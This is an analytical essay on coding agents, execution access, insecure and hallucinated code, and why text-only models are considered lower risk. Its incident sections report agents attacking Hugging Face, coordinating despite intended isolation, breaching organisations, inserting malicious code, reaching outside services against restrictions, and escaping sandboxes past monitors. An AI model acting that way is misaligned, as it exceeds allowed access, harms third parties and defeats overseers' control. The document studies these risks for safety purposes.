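A model that can run code can print the installed version of NumPy, a library for numerical work. If a function works differently in two versions, the model may have learned both behaviors from its training text and have no other way to tell which one applies.

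Agents often use code to get information. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined the test files that five models wrote while repairing software. The files contained more statements that print values from the running program than statements that check whether a condition holds, so many of these "tests" serve partly to show the model what the program is doing.

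When a model runs code to find a bug, the output often doesn't help. Lin and colleagues looked at bugs that Anthropic's agent Claude Code could fix both with and without running tests. They found 164 runs in which it tried to reproduce or locate the bug, and only 49% of these gave information that pointed to the faulty code. Others failed because software was missing or printed only a general message.

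An agent can also learn a lot about a project by using a tool to read its files, without running the project's code. Experiments that take away execution but leave file access therefore measure only part of the difference between an agent and a model in a chat window.

### The same model with and without execution

The best-controlled comparison so far is by Lin and colleagues, who kept each agent's software and model the same and changed only whether it could run the project it was repairing. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from SWE-bench Lite, another selection of repair tasks from real projects. Codex in this table is OpenAI's current coding agent, not the 2021 model.

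| Agent and model | Tasks | Without execution | With execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13% | 14% |

For the two commercial agents, execution added an average of 1.25 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Without execution, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and took about half the time.

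The agents working "without execution" could still read every file and run simple Python commands, but Lin and colleagues told them not to run tests and left out the software that the projects need. Claude Code sometimes ran tests anyway. In a stricter version that blocked the test commands, it solved 63% of the Verified tasks, compared with 67% with full access. Samples of 100 tasks are too small to rule out a benefit of several percentage points from execution. Only one of the six comparisons met the formal standard for showing that the two settings were within five points of each other.

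#### Why execution added so little

Tests gave Codex-S a 40-point gain under more favorable conditions than these agents had. Codex-S had 100 attempts per problem and reliable tests for choosing among them, while a repair agent typically submits one solution and has to decide for itself what to test. If it misunderstands the bug report, its tests are likely to contain the same misunderstanding. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent failed in both settings and where it had run tests after its first edit. At least one of those test runs had passed in 81% of these tasks for Claude Code and 100% for Codex.

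The models were also strong enough to need little feedback. The commercial agents made only one edit in 54% to 66% of cases, depending on the setting. Both models had probably also learned from executed tests during training. If so, the experiment removed execution only from their use, not from their training.

Another possible reason is that the models had memorized the original bug fixes, which are public. Lin and colleagues argue against simple recall because the agents usually wrote different code in the two settings. The code was identical in 24% of Claude Code's cases and 1% of Codex's. However, a model can remember how a bug was fixed without reproducing the fix word for word. They also point out that Qwen2.5-Coder's training data ends before the release of SWE-bench Verified. This is weak evidence because the benchmark was selected from an older collection of bugs whose fixes were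 already public. If the models did rely on memory, running code may help them more on unfamiliar software.

There is too little data to tell whether execution helps more with complicated bugs, as one would also expect. On the 13 Verified bugs whose official fix changed four or more separate places, Claude Code solved six without execution and three with it.

#### Comparisons that change something else

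Chen, Peng and colleagues studied whether agents solve more tasks when they write their own tests. In published runs on the 500 Verified tasks, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The models may differ in other ways, so the researchers also reran four models with prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant. But agents that wrote no tests could still run existing ones and use other commands, so the study measures the value of writing tests, not of running code.

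*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested newer models on series of requests for changes to the same software. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 did 4 to 5 percentage points better when they could see the tests for earlier requests. An agent can run these tests to check that it hasn't broken anything, or read them to find the names and conventions that later requests assume. The experiment doesn't separate these two benefits.

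Running code can help more when it gives the model reliable feedback. In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026), the computer scientist John Regehr describes asking Codex to write routines that compilers use to work out facts about a program's values. On its own, Codex was "not bad at this, but not great." Regehr then gave it tools that verify whether a routine's conclusions are always true and measure how precise they are. The results were better than any he had seen from a real compiler or from his own group's methods. This is one expert's experience, reported without success rates, but it fits the arithmetic of choosing among attempts, where better tests matter more than extra attempts.

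### Wrong tests and missing specifications

A program can pass many tests and still be incorrect. Regehr examined a C compiler that Claude had written. It had passed a demanding standard set of tests but still had 34 bugs that made it translate programs incorrectly. He argues that tools that generate random test programs would have exposed the bugs if the agent had been able to use those tools during development.

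Tests can also reject correct programs. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of the audited problems. These flawed problems, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the full benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the rest of the benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected working solutions.

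One set of tests for pylint, a Python code checker, imports a function named `get_annotation`. A solution that does the same job under another name fails before any test of its behaviour runs. In another example from OpenAI, the original change to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate problems. The tests check all three, but the task description mentions only one, so models often fixed that one correctly and still failed.

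These flaws affect the comparison by Lin and colleagues, half of which used SWE-bench Verified. They counted a fix as a failure when it passed the agent's own tests but failed the official ones. OpenAI's audit suggests that some of those fixes were correct, since flawed tests are common in the problems that strong models fail.

SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, has similar problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports a separate audit of the whole set that judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied the solutions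 from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. Access to a computer can therefore raise a model's score by letting it look up the answer.

Running code also doesn't tell an agent what the program should do. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) tested a GPT-5-based repair system on SWE-bench Verified. The system solved 94.3% of the tasks when given the human-written tests that the benchmark normally hides, and 68.0% when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tests from the task description. It could run code in both cases, so the difference comes from the tests.

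Some of this difference reflects the benchmark's flaws, because a system that can read the pylint test can see which function name the test requires. The human-written tests also graded the result, so the 94.3% measures how well the system satisfies known requirements. But the system also solved 93.3% of the tasks for which all the model-written tests correctly detected the bug. Those tasks may have been easier than the rest. Still, the result suggests that the system's main weakness was working out what to test.

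The programmer Simon Willison noted in July 2025 that a model with tools in a loop can solve a problem by brute force if someone can frame the problem that way. The hard part is then choosing the tools and defining success. Regehr knows of no good automatic check for some qualities, such as a sensible overall structure. He once asked an agent for a small addition to a compiler, and it also wrote an elaborate system for coordinating parallel tasks, although that compiler runs only one task at a time. Testing the program's output would not reveal this mistake, because a program with unnecessary code can still produce the right output.

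## Why is a model that cannot run code regarded as lower risk?

A coding agent that can run a test can usually also delete files or connect to other computers. Execution access therefore lets a model's mistakes, and any harmful code it writes, take effect at once. This is the main reason why security specialists and AI developers often treat a model that only writes code as the lower risk. The argument has four premises:

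1. Text has no effect until someone or something acts on it.
2. A person can check the text before acting on it.
3. Without feedback from real systems, long attacks and plans stall on errors.
4. If people have to carry out every action, their speed and number limit what happens.

The conclusion is only that, at equal capability, a model that cannot run code is less dangerous than one that can. The risk may still be high. The argument does not rank models of unequal ability, and differences in ability can arise quickly. According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, GPT-5 scored 27% on a benchmark of capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises in hacking, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% a few months later. If the older model had a command line and the newer one only a chat window, the four premises would not be enough to determine which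 was more dangerous.

### When text takes effect

A written command to erase a disk does nothing until a computer runs it. OpenAI's precautions with Codex in 2021 followed this logic. Chen and colleagues note that GitHub, the source of Codex's training data, is known to contain malicious programs. They did not restrict what Codex wrote, but they ran its programs in a sandbox designed to stop them from modifying the host computer, gaining lasting access to it, reading sensitive material or sending data out. Firewall rules blocked all network connections except those needed to control the experiment.

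In those tests the results went to the researchers for grading, and Codex did not receive them. Running a program can thus be dangerous even if the model learns nothing from the run. Execution access combines two things, the effects of the code and the return of the results, and common arrangements differ in both:

| Arrangement | Where the code runs | Does the model get the result? |
|---|---|---|
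| Chat window | on the user's computer, if the user runs it | only if the user pastes it back |
| OpenAI's tests of Codex in 2021 | in a sandbox | no |
| Coding agent in a sandbox | in a sandbox | yes, automatically |
| Coding agent on live systems | on computers that people rely on | yes, automatically |

The premise that text is inert holds for all four, but software sometimes acts on text when nobody intended it to. For example, if a program copies a model's answers into a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet may treat an answer that begins with an equals sign as a formula and calculate it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company now requires strong isolation for software that runs model-written code, and also for software that an attacker could compromise through the model outputs it processes. A developer who wants the protection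 of a text-only model has to check every program that receives the text.

### Checking before and after

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, distinguishes sharply between writing and running code. In *LLMs Writing Code?*, Rempe (2025) calls letting a model write code "powerful" and letting it execute code "dangerous". Her summary of the association's guidance recommends treating the model as an "untrusted advisor" that makes suggestions, while a person or a trusted program decides what to run. A person should approve any code that changes data, calls outside services or could destroy something. The code should then run in a sandbox that blocks outgoing network connections by default and stops each run after a limit such as 30 seconds.

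Rempe's advice holds up better than her explanation for it. She writes that language models don't "understand" what they are doing, but the experiments with probes and interventions suggest that they represent at least part of what programs do. Even so, a model that can predict exactly what a command will do needs these controls at least as much as one that can't. Insecure code, one of the dangers she lists, is also a risk when the model can't run anything.

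The benefit of human review depends on how carefully the reviewer reads the code. If one script in 1,000 would do serious damage and the reviewer catches nine out of ten of those, about one approved script in 10,000 is harmful. If the reviewer approves everything unread, as many users of generated code do, the rate stays at one in 1,000. Chen and colleagues also raised the possibility in 2021 that a very capable model might write harmful code that survives careful inspection.

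When a text-only model writes code in a chat window, nothing happens while the reviewer hesitates, which helps even an imperfect reviewer. Developers usually let agents act and watch for trouble. Under its rules of August 2026, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The agent may keep working throughout that hour, so a slower review gives it more time to act.

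### Errors and feedback

Some simple arithmetic supports the premise that long plans stall without feedback. If a model gets each of a plan's 20 steps right 90% of the time but has to write the whole plan in advance, every step works in only about 12% of attempts. If it learns after each step whether the step worked, and can try once more, the chance per step rises to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and the chance for the whole plan is

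0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

This assumes that a failed step does no lasting damage to the attempt and that the second try is independent of the first. Either assumption may be wrong, because a failed step in an attack may alert the defenders, and Verma's small models often repeated their failed programs.

Feedback from running code also supplies facts that a model can't predict, such as how other people have set up their computers. The premise that a model is lower risk if it cannot run code is strongest when an task depends on such facts. It is weaker for software that the model can read or already knows. For example, the commercial repair agents that Lin and colleagues studied did almost as well without running code.

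Feedback doesn't stop agents from getting stuck either. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports OpenAI's measurements of its own agents, which had tools, between January and July 2026. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

A user can also give feedback to a model without tools by running its program, pasting the error message into the chat, and repeating this with each new version as often as they like. The lack of automatic feedback is therefore a serious obstacle for a model acting alone, but it only slows down a person determined to use the model for an attack.

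A model's response to failure may matter more than how often it fails. A text-only model that reaches a dead end can only tell the user, while an agent can try another way, including one that its developer never meant to allow. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence helps it solve hard problems but also gives it more opportunities for unwanted actions. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed, and paused access to the model.

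### Speed and number

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the attack with OpenAI's cooperation. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

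A person who spent 30 seconds on each of those messages and files would need about 583 hours, or almost 15 working weeks. Coordination on this scale would have been impractical if people had needed to pass on every message by hand.

Being unable to run code limits a popular chatbot less, since millions of people may carry out its suggestions. They act separately and each decides whether to continue, so it would be hard for a model to direct them in a joint operation. But a flaw repeated in the code it gives them can spread without any coordination, and the model's inability to run code does little to contain it.

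### The older debate about tools and agents

People argued about a similar distinction long before language models could write useful programs. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised an early AI safety organisation for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. In his terms, a tool calculates which action would best serve some goal and presents the result to a person, while an agent also carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it so that the driver can decide whether to take it. He thought that even very advanced AI might work as a tool, in which case some of the arguments that AI would cause a catastrophe would not apply.

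Karnofsky's case relies on the first two premises, that output is inert and that a person can check it. A language model's output in a chat window is about as inert as a Google Maps route, but it is harder to check. A driver can compare the suggested route with the alternatives on the map, whereas a thousand lines of generated code come without the other options or what each would lead to.

In the best-known reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that people would have strong reasons to turn tools into agents. A system that acts by itself is faster and cheaper than one that waits for a person, so companies that use agents will tend to outcompete those that don't. An agent can also choose which data to gather, which experiment to run and what to compute next, and these choices help it learn and solve problems.

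This reply doesn't contradict the comparative claim, since a tool could be safer than an equally capable agent even if nobody wanted to keep it a tool. Branwen disputes that the two would stay equally capable and that the restriction would last. The history of coding products fits his prediction, and so does OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face attack, when it had a very recent reason to avoid code execution but still found it hard to work without it. OpenAI stopped all runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. But it says that it restored a more limited way to execute code "fairly quickly", and that the stricter security requirements caused great cost and delay to its research.

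### How OpenAI's rules treat execution access

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which determines the safeguards its models need, classifies models mostly by capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a model as High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and as Critical capability if it could open up new ones. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development. These levels apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, for which execution access matters most, were only research categories in 2025, with tests and threat models still under development.

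A model can reach the High level in cybersecurity without tools. The definition that ITPro quotes covers models that can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems. It also covers models that can "meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions, which a model can do through chat alone. OpenAI lists restricting what a model can access as a safeguard, alongside monitoring and control of outgoing network traffic. Under this scheme, removing a model's tools may make it less dangerous to use but doesn't change its capability level.

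By August 2026, OpenAI was giving execution access much more weight in its day-to-day rules. It had focused its monitoring on work that could combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It then extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, its next major model, might have Critical cyber capabilities, and began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The system checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

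These duties apply when a model is both highly capable and connected to tools, a rule that closely matches the comparative argument. They don't show that OpenAI considers Astra harmless without tools, because monitoring is expensive and a company would sensibly start where a model's output can do damage most directly.

### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was the largest of several incidents that became public in the summer of 2026. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its models could find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems if safeguards were insufficient. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

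The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that most of the activity came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and that two actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had access to the open internet, but according to OpenAI, nobody had told them explicitly how they could use it. The Institute considers the lack of explicit rules a possible contributing cause.

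Several later cases of this kind began with ordinary research questions rather than a tester's request to hack something. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* describes agents that used unintended methods to access public data held by two US government agencies. The research group Transluce also found evidence that an agent, apparently from OpenAI, had tried and failed to break into a Department of Education website. OpenAI found no sign that its agents had compromised the systems of the Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the agencies involved.

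All these models could act on live systems, and the incidents would not have happened in the same way without that access. We don't need a controlled experiment to know this, because an agent with no connection to Hugging Face can't attack it. The incidents also support the premise about human checking. Nobody at OpenAI approved the attack on Hugging Face step by step, and it's hard to imagine that 700 people would have done so. Tech Policy Press' *The real lesson of OpenAI's rogue agent isn't alignment* argues more broadly that agents have gone from writing code to taking part in the network themselves.

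The incidents are much weaker evidence of how large the difference in risk is, because nobody gave the same models the same tasks without tools and recorded the harm that followed. Text-only models are missing from a list of break-ins carried out by models because they can't carry one out. Harm from code they write would happen on a user's computer, and the user might never trace it to the model, whereas developers could search records of their agents' actions.

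The comparison is also harder because the agents in these incidents ran on some of the most capable models of the time, and many were working on hacking tasks. The 700 agents were communicating with one another, so they don't count as 700 independent pieces of evidence. The incidents are strong evidence that being able to run code gives a model a direct way to cause harm, but we can't tell from them what share of the total harm from coding models happens this way.

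### The pause in tool use

On September 20, 2026, another OpenAI agent got around its restrictions. The model was in training on a task that required it to find obscure information without internet access. It reached a public chatbot, tested it with a simple question, then sent 18 more requests for help. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic shutdown failed to trigger and that staff stopped the test manually two and a half hours after they received an alert. The harm was slight, but the delay shows that monitoring can be much weaker than approval in advance.

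OpenAI stopped the affected training run, then announced that it would also pause all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model to obtain its output. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had carried out further red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses.

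Read literally, the announcement allowed the models to continue producing text without tools, which suggests that OpenAI considered this acceptable but not the other uses. However, *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's work on preparing for self-improving AI, wrote that "all inference" for the most capable models remained stopped. If he was being precise, text-only use had stopped too, and the pause is weaker evidence that OpenAI distinguished between use with and without tools.

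The phrase "defined broadly" also matters because the September agent caused the problem by sending messages to an outside service, which a model can do with a search tool even if it cannot run programs. A model that cannot run code may therefore still be able to act. Its risk depends more on whether any of its output can trigger an action without a person's approval.

The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on October 1. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services, which let them escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says that it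 fixed these problems and that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort to exploit.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

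When training resumed, OpenAI barred the models from the internet. Its long-term solution was to restrict what a model can reach through its tools and to strengthen the sandboxes. This keeps most of the benefits of running code, but it makes safety depend on the sandbox, and OpenAI's agents had just found several ways out of it.

### Testing without tools

One objection to the lower-risk argument is that it can mislead developers when they test a model. They might test it only in a chat window, see it fail to complete a long attack, and conclude that it is safe to release. Someone may later connect the same model to a command line, creating a danger that the test didn't measure.

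The size of the error depends on the task. Running tests to choose among many programs helped Codex-S a great deal, while running code hardly helped those repair agents. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction to a score from a test without tools, and would have to test the model with tools to find out reliably what it can do with them.

A short test with tools may also miss risks that arise during a long task, because the agent may gain new capabilities as it works. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too much on a single assessment of the model's intent at the start of the Hugging Face test. Alabi argues that each new capability should lead to a new assessment of what the model can do, which tools it may use and whether the task should continue.

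This objection is consistent with the claim that a model is less dangerous without tools. A test without tools understates the danger only if tools increase the harm a model can do. But it would be a mistake to conclude that a model without tools is not very dangerous, because the tools are the easiest part of the system to change.

Testing a model with tools is itself risky. The attack on Hugging Face, the breaches Anthropic disclosed and the actions the UK AI Security Institute recorded all happened during evaluations. To find out how dangerous a connected model is, a developer has to connect it to something, and the more realistic the test, the more damage a failure can do. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research when it began moving its paused work into more secure environments in August.

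## What harm can come from a model that only writes code?

People usually ask a model for code because they want to run it. Even if the model can't execute code itself, a person will in most cases run the code later. Its effects depend on its flaws, the intentions of the person who runs it, and whether anyone reads it first.

### Code that works but isn't secure

A program can do exactly what its user asked for and still be unsafe, because an attacker can give it input that the user never thought of. This line of Python adds an incoming message to a log, the file in which a program records what happens:

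```
log.write(f"[{time}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

The line of code logs the message "hello" correctly. But if a message contains a line break followed by text that looks like another log entry, the log will contain an entry for an event that never happened, and someone investigating a break-in may believe it. Removing line breaks from the message first prevents this, but a unit test that uses "hello" passes with or without that fix.

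GitHub released Copilot, a coding assistant based on Codex, in June 2021. That summer, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues wrote 89 unfinished programs for *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) and had Copilot complete each in up to 25 ways. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs had a security flaw. They had picked tasks where a simple working solution could easily contain a well-known flaw, so the 40% doesn't apply to Copilot's code in general. They point out that Copilot, like Codex, continues code in a way that is likely but not necessarily safe, and that it learned from a lot of flawed code. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from about 37% to 27%.

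People could in principle catch such flaws before using the code. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people five security-related programming tasks, such as opening a file only if it is in a permitted folder. Of these people, 33 could use an assistant based on Codex, which only returned text that they could copy into their programs. Those with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than the other 14 in four of the five tasks, and they were more likely to believe their code was secure.

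Most of the participants were students, and the groups were small. An earlier experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, which used only C, found about 10% more security bugs with an assistant than without one. The two results are compatible, because Perry and colleagues also got mixed results on their one task in C.

#### Flaw rates of newer models

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues tested 32 models on 119 short tasks in five programming languages. Each task involves an operation with a known security risk but doesn't mention security. They ran every program through ordinary tests and a security test, which used an input designed to exploit the flaw. The table gives the share of single attempts that passed the ordinary tests but failed the security test. The older models' values are approximate because they are calculated from the newest models'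 values and the study's reported differences between versions.

| Flagship model | Working but insecure |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | about 30% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | about 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 13% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | about 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | about 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 28% |

The Google figures understate the company's progress. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a working program in 69% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 94%, so the share of attempts that produced a working and secure program rose from about 38% to 66%.

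Nearly every model still writes log entries like the one above without removing line breaks, and the newest models also have flaws that earlier ones avoided. When a task called for searching a text, older flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that searched for the exact words. The newest ones write code that treats the search term as a regular expression, which is a pattern describing the text to find. Some of these patterns take an enormous amount of time to check, so an attacker who supplies one can tie up the computer.

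The libraries a program uses can greatly affect its security. One flaw in checking digital signatures appeared in 73% of the working Go programs and 4% of the working Python programs. The Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm before it will check a signature, so the models almost always named one.

*Broken by Default* (2026) reports higher rates, between 48% and 62%, for seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. All these rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks, and none of them measures the share of everyday generated code that is insecure.

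Letting the model run its code wouldn't remove these flaws. When an agent runs ordinary tests on the log program, they pass. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, reports that in one benchmark of coding agents, most of the working solutions were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. An agent could attack its own program to look for flaws, but it would first have to identify possible attacks.

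### Packages that don't exist

Most programs rely on packages, collections of ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry. Python's main registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm. The command `pip install`, followed by a name, fetches whatever PyPI holds under that name, and the package can run code on the user's computer as soon as it is installed.

Models sometimes recommend packages that nobody has published. An attacker can collect the names of such packages by asking a model many programming questions, then register a harmful package under one of them. If the model later recommends that name to another user, they may install the attacker's code. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), Seth Larson suggested the term "slopsquatting" for this in April 2025.

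In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen et al. (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended and 21.7% of those that open models recommended did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names in all.

An attacker can exploit an invented package name only if a model repeats it. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The model gave the same invented name every time in 43% of cases and never gave it again in 39%. So a large share of these names come consistently from the model's probabilities, and making sampling less random doesn't remove them.

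#### Counts from 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same requests to five newer models. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now did about as well as the others. Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion weights, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Letting the models look up relevant information first reduced this to 11.5%.

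All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. He suggests that the models learned some of these names from tutorials that refer to packages informally, and produced others by extending naming conventions to cases where they don't apply. An attacker who registers a package under such a name could reach users of several companies' models at once.

These counts are easy to get wrong. Churilov had earlier reported 127 shared names, partly because he had counted some correct code as mistaken. In Python, the name used to import a package can differ from the package's own name. For example, `import yaml` loads the PyYAML package. Correcting this and other errors lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

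Attackers have used few of the invented names so far. Of the 2,282 that Churilov checked, someone registered 25 within about six months. One contained malware, two were empty, and he did not inspect the other 22. If 3% of answers include an invented name and 1% of such names get registered, about 3 in 10,000 answers point to a package registered afterwards. The real figure could be higher, because attackers would choose names that models repeat often. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware.

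Checking that a package exists before installing it does not protect the user once an attacker has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the suspicious names already belonged to low-quality lookalikes of well-known packages. An existence check missed all of these, so catching them required a second program that judged each package by its name and registry record.

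If a model can't run commands, a person has to type the install command and can look up the package first. An agent can install it within seconds. If the model invented the package name and nobody has registered it, the agent gets an error message and can correct itself. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error message.

### When the attacker runs the code

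Someone who wants to attack others with a model's code can run it on their own computer, so the model's inability to run code protects victims only as far as it slows the attacker down. Collecting invented package names, for instance, requires only text from a model, and Churilov estimates that a search as large as his would cost about $1,160.

How much a text-only model helps an attacker depends on how much of the work is writing software. Suppose an attacker plans to break into 100 organisations one at a time. Writing the software takes 40 hours and each break-in takes the attacker another two, for a total of 240 hours. A model that cuts the writing to four hours reduces the total by 15%, to 204 hours. An agent that also carries out the break-ins, with ten minutes of supervision for each, reduces it to about 21 hours.

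If victims install the software themselves, a text-only model can save the attacker nearly as much time as an agent. A harmful package needs almost no extra work for each new victim, so writing it is most of the job. Harmful software could already spread widely before coding agents were common. Spracklen and colleagues cite a count of 245,000 malicious packages discovered in public registries in 2023.

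A text-only model may make the biggest difference to people who couldn't have written the software without it. They also have more trouble than experts when the software fails on an unfamiliar computer, and an agent's ability to test and revise would help them most there. But a novice can paste error messages into a chat as easily as an expert can.

A developer can reduce this kind of misuse by training a model to refuse harmful requests and by monitoring its use. Both are harder when a request looks harmless. Administrators and intruders both have uses for a program that searches a network for weaknesses, and they may ask for it in the same words. The developer sees only the conversation when the model is used in a chat window, but may also see which computers the program contacts when the model runs as an agent.

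### More code and fewer readers

Human review could stop many of these harms, but only if people have time for it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

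The company is unusual because it placed no limits on spending for AI tools and let developers decide when to start using them. The main estimate by He et al. is that AI raised each developer's output about 1.5 times and that company-wide trends caused the rest of the increase. The share of code written by AI also varies widely between organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable use of AI in 17% of pull requests to open-source AI projects, which excludes any use that left no visible trace.

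At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 1,000 pull requests before, there were about 3,100 afterwards. The number without any human review therefore rose from about 110 to about 990, or ninefold.

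The decline affected all of the company's code, and AI-authored pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same developer in the same month. The study of open-source AI projects had a similar result. AI-written pull requests typically had a review rate 8.1 percentage points lower than others, but the gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor appropriate weight. Differences between the people who use AI may thus explain more of the gap than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

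#### What flat revert rates can show

The company's code did not visibly get worse. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. The share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is good evidence against a sudden rise in obvious failures. When a change breaks a product for its users, developers usually notice quickly and undo it. If AI-written changes had broken products much more often than human ones, the share of reverts should have gone up.

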